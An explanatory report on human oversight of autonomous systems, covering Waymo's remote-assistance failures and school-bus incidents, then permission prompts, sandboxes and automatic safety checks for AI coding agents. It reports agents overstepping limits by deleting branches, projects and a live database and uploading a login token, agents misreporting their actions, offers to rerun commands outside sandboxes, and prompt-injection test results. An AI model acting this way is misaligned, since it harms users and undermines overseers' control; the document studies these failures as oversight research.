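Accounts differ on how many cars got stuck. After a city hearing in March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, a count that could include the same car more than once.

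Waymo's filing shows that 1,593 is the number of stops, since only 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 p.m. Each stop lasted at least 120 seconds, and the cars averaged nearly two stops each. The commission defines such a stop as one in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, although Waymo says it can't always tell whether the help was necessary. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. That is consistent with SFCTA's report from the hearing that people had to retrieve 63 cars, some of which were parked out of the way of traffic.

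The count of 1,593 stops is an imperfect measure of the trouble the confirmation requests caused. Waymo points out that some cars had stopped because of traffic jams or other drivers' behavior. But a car that blocked an intersection for 110 seconds would not appear in the count, and one that blocked it for half an hour would count only once. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

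The cars could evidently handle dark signals in most cases. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the blackout, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all the long stops happened at dark signals, roughly 5,400 crossings involved no long stop.

But a few stopped cars in the wrong places can do a lot of harm. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency workers moved two cars themselves. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also slow to answer that evening, and city officials complained that one response took almost an hour.

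### How the queue grew

The number of requests and the time agents spent on each are not public, so these figures are only an illustration. If 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 40 a minute. If cars send 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute and reaches 300 after half an hour. A car that joins the queue then waits 7.5 minutes for agents to answer the requests ahead of it.

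If new requests fall to 20 a minute after that half hour, the queue still takes another 15 minutes to clear.

| Minutes since the surge began | New requests per minute | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that joins now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 50 | 150 | 3.75 minutes |
| 30 | 50, then 20 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 40 | 20 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 45 | 20 | 0 | None |

Within eight minutes, the wait for a new request is long enough to count as a stoppage under the commission's definition, even though the agents haven't slowed down and requests arrive only 25% faster than they can handle them.

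On an ordinary day, requests tend to have unrelated causes. One car may encounter a badly parked truck, while another needs someone to check whether a passenger has left a mess. If 800 cars each send one request an hour at unrelated times, about 13 arrive in an average minute. The number varies, but it almost never comes near 40, so 20 agents look like more than enough.

In a blackout, all 800 cars keep coming to dark traffic lights at the same time. If each sends a request every 16 minutes instead of every hour, the total reaches 50 a minute. A company that set its staffing from months of ordinary days would have had no warning of this, because requests would rarely have coincided on those days. Smaller outages wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since Waymo says its confirmation rule worked in those.

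Adding staff is expensive. Five more agents would be enough for 50 requests a minute, but a worse outage might produce 100, which would take 50 agents. Most of them would have nothing to do on most days. Waymo's centers share the work, so it can move agents from other cities' requests to San Francisco's, but those cities still need some agents.

A real queue would also be less orderly than the one in the table. A waiting car can't drive to another dark signal and send a second request, which limits how long the queue can get. But a car that receives its answer may reach another dark signal two blocks later and join the queue again. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If an agent tells a car to go while another Waymo is stuck in front of it, the car still can't move until someone deals with the one in front. Before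 Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which he has seen elsewhere in the industry, could have made the delays worse than the shortage of staff alone would have.

### One answer for the whole fleet

Waymo wrote in its blog post that it had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale. The first section's rule for approval steps treats the burden of asking as the same for every question. But during the blackout, each additional question also lengthened the wait for every car later in the queue and for the people stuck behind those cars. A confirmation that was worthwhile for 50 cars could therefore be harmful for 800, even if the agents' judgment was just as good.

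The agents were also answering nearly the same question repeatedly. One person could have established once that the power was out across a neighborhood. Waymo has since built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which sends that information to all its cars there at once. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the March hearing that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" when they come to dark traffic lights. An internal alert now also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase.

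This seems better than hiring more agents because it removes the requests instead of answering them faster. However, it also removes a check on each crossing. The value of that check depends on how often agents told a car not to go and how often they were right, and Waymo's filing includes neither figure. The thousands of successful crossings suggest that the cars could usually manage without confirmation, but agents had confirmed some of those crossings.

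Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the stalled cars looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, since Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

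Waymo's timeline partly supports him. The company had known since noon that traffic lights were failing, and had lost power at its own buildings by 3 p.m., yet it kept carrying passengers until almost an hour after requests surged. In the illustration, that would be long enough for a long queue to form. Suspending service earlier might not have prevented every jam, because the cars would still have had to get to a parking place or the depot, and many would have crossed dark intersections on the way. A suspension would have worked best before 5 p.m., while the agents were still keeping up, but Waymo had little sign of trouble on the road then.

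During a storm on 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before it paused service at around 11 a.m. That response is closer to what Koopman had recommended, but the storm doesn't test the change to how the cars handle dark signals, because flooded streets pose a different problem.

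### When nobody answers

A driverless car that cannot finish its trip should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over somewhere safe. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe even if no specialist responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that its cars can also find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance.

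On 20 December the cars apparently still had a working connection, but the service at the other end was too busy to reply, and Waymo had designed the cars to wait. A rule that applies only when the connection fails doesn't help when the queue is long. A timeout would have covered both cases, because it would take effect after, say, a minute without an answer, whatever the cause. Software agents often need timeouts for the same reason.

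Choosing what the car should do when time runs out on a confirmation request is harder. At a dark traffic light, it might cross as it would at any four-way stop, or at least get out of the intersection and park. It should stay stopped for a school bus that is picking up children, but staying stopped in a freeway lane could cause a serious crash. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at two miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

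Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a minimal risk condition. He wants the industry's technical standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. Waymo claims a category of automation in which the car can always reach safety by itself, but by his argument such a car arguably belongs in a lower category.

Hundreds of stopped robotaxis can close streets. Engineers can miss this risk when they consider one car at a time, because a single stopped robotaxi is unlikely to hit anyone and drivers can usually get around it. Robotaxis are most likely to stop together in a disaster, when ambulances and fire engines most need the streets. An earthquake might also cut off wireless communication, as Smith warns, and then no number of agents could help.

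A company can also limit how many cars might need help. The robotaxi company Zoox told Markey in its reply that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer cars available if they have too much to do. In the illustration above, 20 agents could keep up with 640 cars that each sent a request every 16 minutes, so the company would need to take 160 of its 800 cars off the road. It would lose some fares, but the remaining cars would keep moving.

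### A wrong answer in Austin

Less than a month after the blackout, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, received a quick but wrong answer to a confirmation request. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on a wide street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for these signals on a street like this.

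An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

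The car's software had correctly stopped it, and the agent's answer released it, which is the opposite of what the approval step was for. Whether it would have been better not to ask depends on what the software would otherwise have done. If it would have waited for the bus to leave, asking only did harm, but if it would have decided to go after a few seconds anyway, the agent only failed to prevent a mistake.

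The car's ability to reject advice didn't help. It works well when the advice conflicts with something the car can detect, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It is much weaker when the car asks because its software is unsure, since the software then has little basis for overruling the reply. In this case, the car asked because it couldn't reliably tell whether the bus's signals were on.

The NTSB has not yet said why the agent answered "No". Four drivers had passed the bus by then, which may have made it look as though the signals were off, but that is a guess. A slow connection seems an unlikely cause, because the bus was standing still and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed what the agent saw.

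The mistaken "No" was also much worse than a mistaken "Yes" would have been, because it sent an empty car past children boarding a bus instead of making it wait briefly. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car proceeds in such a situation. This would take a few more seconds of staff time, which is reasonable for a rare question about children, but doing it for every dark signal would have made the blackout's queue worse.

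Waymo's earlier trouble with school buses came mainly from its driving software, not remote assistance. In a recall notice to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company traced the incidents to software released in August 2025. With that software, a car that had stopped for a bus could drive on to avoid obstructing it, without needing a human's permission. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations from this fault and corrected it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

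Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterward. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo vehicle that passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. It is unclear how many of these later cases involved a wrong answer from an agent.

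In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman disagrees in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimating that Waymo's cars broke the law around school buses perhaps ten times as often as people do. He also criticizes Waymo for refusing the Austin school district's request to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so its findings about the agent's answer may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

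### What the companies would not tell Markey

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo was the only one with agents overseas, and it did not require them to hold an American driver's license. Typical one-way transmission times ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Tesla was unusual in letting its remote staff drive a car directly, at up to ten miles an hour.

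Transmission time would be a serious danger, as the report by Markey's staff treats it, if someone were steering the car remotely. It matters much less when an agent answers questions while the car brakes and steers itself. Waymo's overseas centers add a tenth of a second to each message, whereas a car in the illustrative queue waited seven and a half minutes. Markey's staff make a stronger argument when they cite the Austin case against the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

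The refusal to say how often people step in is probably the most important finding. Markey's office wants the figure because it would show how independent the cars are. It would also help a city estimate how a large outage might affect its streets. Anyone who knew the number of requests per hour, the time each takes and the number of agents on duty could repeat the arithmetic above with real figures.

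Waymo argues that such numbers are trade secrets that would help its competitors. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported on 9 January 2026 that the company gave the same reason when it first declined to tell the California commission how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily published the number of stoppages. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that companies would earn more trust by being open about their cars' limitations, including the need for remote staff. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many cars it had for each remote agent or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

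## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Companies that make AI coding agents have been more open than driverless-vehicle companies about how people respond to their systems' requests. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has measured how often reviewers catch bad requests. The rate was so low that the company now leaves most approval decisions to an automatic check by default.

### Why the agents asked

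A coding agent works in a loop. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug in a shop's checkout page, and an AI model chooses an action. A program on the user's computer carries it out and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. A long task can take hundreds of actions. Many are shell commands, the typed instructions that developers use to run tests, install software, or move and delete files.

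A coding agent usually has the same access to the computer as its user, so a mistake can do damage far outside the project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared copy of the code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. The models were trying to help but did more than the user wanted. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, or follow hostile instructions planted in a file or web page (prompt injection).

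Anthropic made Claude Code stop and ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Reviewing the finished code in a pull request can't replace this check, because a command that deletes a database or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

The problem was that one task could produce dozens of prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work. One said that prompts defeated the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another read the requests before answering and found it exhausting.

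### How users avoided the prompts

Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. A narrow rule might cover only a code formatter. A rule that covers everything run through Python is nearly the same as allowing any command, because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. Users can also click "don't ask again" or start the agent in bypass permissions mode, which has no prompts.

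Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives usage figures, which the company published in August with data from around June:

| Way of avoiding prompts | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Writing an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Using bypass mode, or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Starting in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

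Most of the allow-rules seem to have been broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with allow-rules. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In practice, then, many people would have had hardly any check without an automatic one.

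Users approved 97% of the prompts they saw. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' follow-up survey, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was too small to be reliable.

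Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and get more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people used agents and how long they had been using them.

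### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is developers' slang for running an agent without permission prompts.) Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest covered demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that could lead to harm.

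In 80 of the 290 reports, one cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, including a few of those 80, the agent asked for approval but the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. Among the harmful cases with a known outcome, 40% involved a loss that the user could not fully undo. One user of the agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could remove some duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

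These reports can't show how often agents do damage, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong. They also don't show that prompts would have protected the 80 users who had turned them off, since that depends on whether those users would have read the prompts.

### Sandboxes and automatic checks

A sandbox limits which files and networks a command can reach, and it works whether or not the user is paying attention. OpenAI's agent, Codex, relies on one. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that by default Codex has no network access, can typically touch only the current project, and must ask before going further. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company requires the sandbox for its own staff, allows connections to expected destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

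Sandboxes also have drawbacks. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Some blocked ordinary tests and builds, and the agent would then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off. An agent can also still delete files inside the sandbox.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature of the same name that handles the remaining prompts without asking the user. The sandbox and its limits stay the same, but when Codex asks to go beyond them, a separate agent decides. The agent considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action. If it refuses, Codex can often find a safer way to continue.

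OpenAI reports that sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of the requests it gets, which is even higher than the approval rate among Claude Code's users. Neither rate measures how many harmful requests were approved.

Claude Code's version, auto mode, checks more of what the agent does:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions covered by the user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode suspends the broad ones.
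2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can normally see and reverse them later.
3. A separate AI model, the classifier, looks at everything else, including most shell commands. It first gives a quick yes or no, and leans toward blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case and decides again.
5. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user.
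6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user present, it ends the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files the agent has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing approval and keeps hostile text in those files from reaching the classifier. But the classifier may have little information about what a command will affect.

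Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by agents its own staff used. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also let more bad actions through. On a separate set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the full check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission.

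At an error rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 such actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistaken block. If each block stopped the agent until a person answered, many overnight jobs would be stuck by morning. With auto mode, the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a mistaken block.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study comparing human reviewers with auto mode. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

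| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

According to Anthropic's figures, the testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Having the testers also review what auto mode allowed would have added little, since they refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through.

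Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This looks like the habituation that Vista's prompts encouraged. In the first section's worked example, asking saved time only if the catch rate was above 10%. Under the same assumptions, these prompts would have saved time early in a session but not later.

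Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

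### How much the results show

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it run for longer, so its findings deserve scrutiny. The testers were probably less careful than they would be on their own projects, because they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have helped them catch the planted command. It presumably had little to do with their work, which should also have helped, since mistakes by real agents tend to look more relevant.

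The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors an automatic check. The check did somewhat worse on the 52 real cases, catching 83%. That is still about six times the testers' rate, so the biases would have to be very large to reverse the result for commands like these.

I would be less confident about the fall from 17% to 5%.

Testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so those who reached 50 prompts may have been the least careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous command was random or how many harmless commands the testers refused.

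The flagged sessions are weaker evidence, because the percentages depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose manual approval and auto mode each led to 63 seriously harmful sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions but 2,625 auto mode sessions, many of them for trivial reasons, seriously harmful sessions would make up 6.3% and 2.4% of those flagged, even though their number was equal. People who choose auto mode may also differ from those who approve actions manually in experience or in the work they do.

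The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that constant approval doesn't make people safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that auto mode missed 11% of the commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation, especially on prompt injection. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with the checks turned off, so the test mostly shows that the models themselves resisted. The test is more informative about Auto-review, which cut the success rate of attacks on an OpenAI model from 19.03% to 5.83%.

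### Independent tests

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with developers. In the nearest study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

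People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven that went too far. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and referred the other ten, including all seven of these. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the first group, so removing almost half the prompts saved only 22 seconds in total.

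Both groups did far better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. The 13.6% may therefore be due more to the number and obscurity of the prompts Anthropic's testers saw than to a fixed limit on human attention. The two kinds of mistake also differ, because some people might welcome an unrequested call to the airport, but hardly anyone wants a dangerous command.

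A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among the people who reviewed each action individually.

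Automatic checks have done badly when the user's request was vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but an agent proposed deleting a colleague's files and the check approved it.

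Across such tasks, the three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark permitted. The researchers then put the same actions to the checks again, with and without a sentence stating the limits:

| Agent | Forbidden actions approved, vague request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, vague request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
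|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These figures don't describe ordinary work, because the benchmark's requests were often deliberately ambiguous. Claude Code's results also rest on only 24 forbidden actions, of which its check approved 13, 10 and 16 on different occasions. But the table does show that the checks usually lacked the relevant rule. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help.

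A person who knows whose files they meant could catch such a mistake if they read the prompt. Stating the limits at the start would take less effort. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 operations tasks on each agent with the limits included, none proposed a forbidden action. But the researchers took those limits from the answer key, and real users may not think of them until something goes wrong.

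A command that looks harmless can also mislead a reviewer. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. Each project has its own instructions for what to clear, so the command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another. Neither a person nor a classifier can tell from the command alone which will happen.

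The Caper system runs a coding agent's command in a sandbox, records what changed and gives that record to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. In tests with harmful behavior hidden in the project's tools, Caper let harm through in 7.8% of tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper works only for changes that a computer can undo, so it has to block network access while the command runs.

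### Auto mode becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, it was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions without a user present, and those configured for American health-privacy rules, still started with manual approval.

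The company reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Some of the difference may be because the most active developers are the most likely to turn it on. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were switching off the checks altogether to avoid tiresome prompts.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps, on the same three plans. Its published safety data cover only Claude Code. Yan's participants were more like the users of these other apps, and they were much better at refusing a purchase or a public post than Anthropic's testers were at refusing a command. The argument for replacing human approval is therefore weaker in these apps than the 13.6% suggests, unless they would otherwise ask for approval as often as Claude Code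 did.

### Rejecting plans and interrupting work

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently still read some of what the agent shows them.

A plan is easier to judge because it describes the work in terms of what the user wants. It also comes early, so rejecting it wastes little. In Horvitz's terms, the user's answer to a plan is more worth asking for because it is much harder to predict than the answer to a routine command. Many users probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch harmful actions. An agent can also run a harmful command while following a good plan.

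Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than it should have (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command.

The survey also cites a 2026 Anthropic study of millions of Claude Code sessions. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Some of the extra interruptions may occur because users who no longer get prompts can object only by interrupting. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give agents harder tasks.

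Interrupting an agent works well when it has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is little use against a deletion that takes a second. A sandbox or an automatic check is better suited to preventing that. The same survey also found that supervision is demanding, with 63% of developers rating at least half of ten supervision activities, such as keeping track of changes, as very or extremely demanding.

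### The case for keeping people involved

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame poor design for much of people's weak performance as reviewers. They argue that nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so a person has to assess its work as it happens. But someone who mostly approves an agent's work, they say, gets less practice at doing that work and becomes worse at recognizing mistakes.

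They also warn that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than good.

The paper's evidence for the loss of skill is suggestive and comes largely from other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early research such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Its proposed remedies include grouping related actions into one review, asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, and giving them breaks and regular practice without AI. The paper does not test these remedies on users of coding agents.

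Another remedy is to plant known errors and measure how often reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment did this once, and an employer could do it regularly with its own reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that people will adapt to supervising agents as they did to using search engines, because a supervisor has to authorize actions while a plan unfolds rather than judge a page. They also doubt that better-behaved models will make oversight unnecessary, since that depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They want people to make fewer and better-supported decisions rather than approve every command, so their position is closer to Anthropic's than their title suggests.

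In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval during the work. They wrote that none of the systems relied on an AI model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and took this as evidence that people are indispensable. The spread of auto mode since August has weakened that argument, although Claude Code still has fixed rules and can fall back on the user.

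Their better argument is that a request often leaves out something only the user knows, which no model, however capable, can supply. Yang and colleagues' results support this. The missing information is a reason to ask the user what they meant, but not necessarily to ask about each command.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to settings that let the agent change live data during development work. An approval prompt might have prevented it if the user had read the prompt, but keeping the agent out of the live database would have prevented it even if the user was not paying attention.

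Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. It had earlier conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checks every action. This is consistent with its experiment, because a specialist examining one database change is in a very different position from a tester facing a fifty-first prompt.

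However, developers don't necessarily review actions carefully when the work is important. Wu and colleagues' survey included 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed. For six of seven types of action, these developers reported approving without close review more often than the others did. A company that wants a person to check production changes therefore also has to keep routine prompts away from that person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a check for this purpose that runs clearly safe actions, refuses harmful ones and asks the user only when the intention or target is unclear.

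## Checking an AI agent's work at the end or part way through

A permission prompt lets the user judge whether a single action is safe, but in many tasks the user is more worried about whether the work so far is right. Suppose an agent plans a trip in thirty steps and selects the wrong arrival date in the third. No step is dangerous, so a safety check like Claude Code's auto mode would probably allow them all. But the flights, taxis and restaurants the agent then chooses will be for the wrong days.

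An agent planning a trip has to redo almost all of its work if the user checks only the finished plan. Checking every step leaves little to redo, but the user might as well have planned the trip alone. A few checkpoints along the way may work better than either.

### How people find an agent's mistakes

In *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise three existing agents (Manus, ChatGPT agent and Browser Use). Each person supervised five tasks, for a total of 40 trials. The agents planned travel, filled a grocery cart with pizza ingredients, edited a photo, copied invoices into a spreadsheet and cooked onion soup in the video game Overcooked. People checked every step of their first task and only the results of the other four.

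Participants nearly always followed the same pattern. They first checked whether the final screen showed what they wanted. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They then told the agent what to change and waited while it redid the work from that step on. They checked the result in all 40 trials, diagnosed a problem in 35 and corrected the agent in 33.

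Among the exceptions, people fixed the spreadsheet themselves in two of the invoice trials because the errors were minor and unlikely to affect later steps. In five trials, they failed to identify an error. Some of these involved hotels, where it was unclear what counted as an error, since the agent might choose a slightly more expensive room with better transport nearby. In Overcooked, the agent carried on after its first mistake, and people assumed it would correct it later.

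The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the agent's list of actions included a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. A user who read only the list would have approved the wrong date, so a useful checkpoint has to show the actual state of the work.

Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. But one said of having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". ChatGPT agent lets users take control at any time, but six people said this left them unsure when to look. They had to keep watching or risk missing a mistake.

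### A model of when to check

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that places checkpoints to minimize the expected time for the whole task. In the model, each step has probability p of being right. Once a step goes wrong, all later steps count as wrong until the user finds the first error and the agent redoes the work from there.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

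T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + the sum, for every step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × D + F + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

The terms follow the order of the work:

- C is the time the user takes to confirm the result at step j.
- P(no error) is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right, which is p multiplied by itself j − i times. In that case, only the work after step j remains, and V(j) is its expected time.
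- P(first error at m) is the chance that the steps before m are right and m is wrong.
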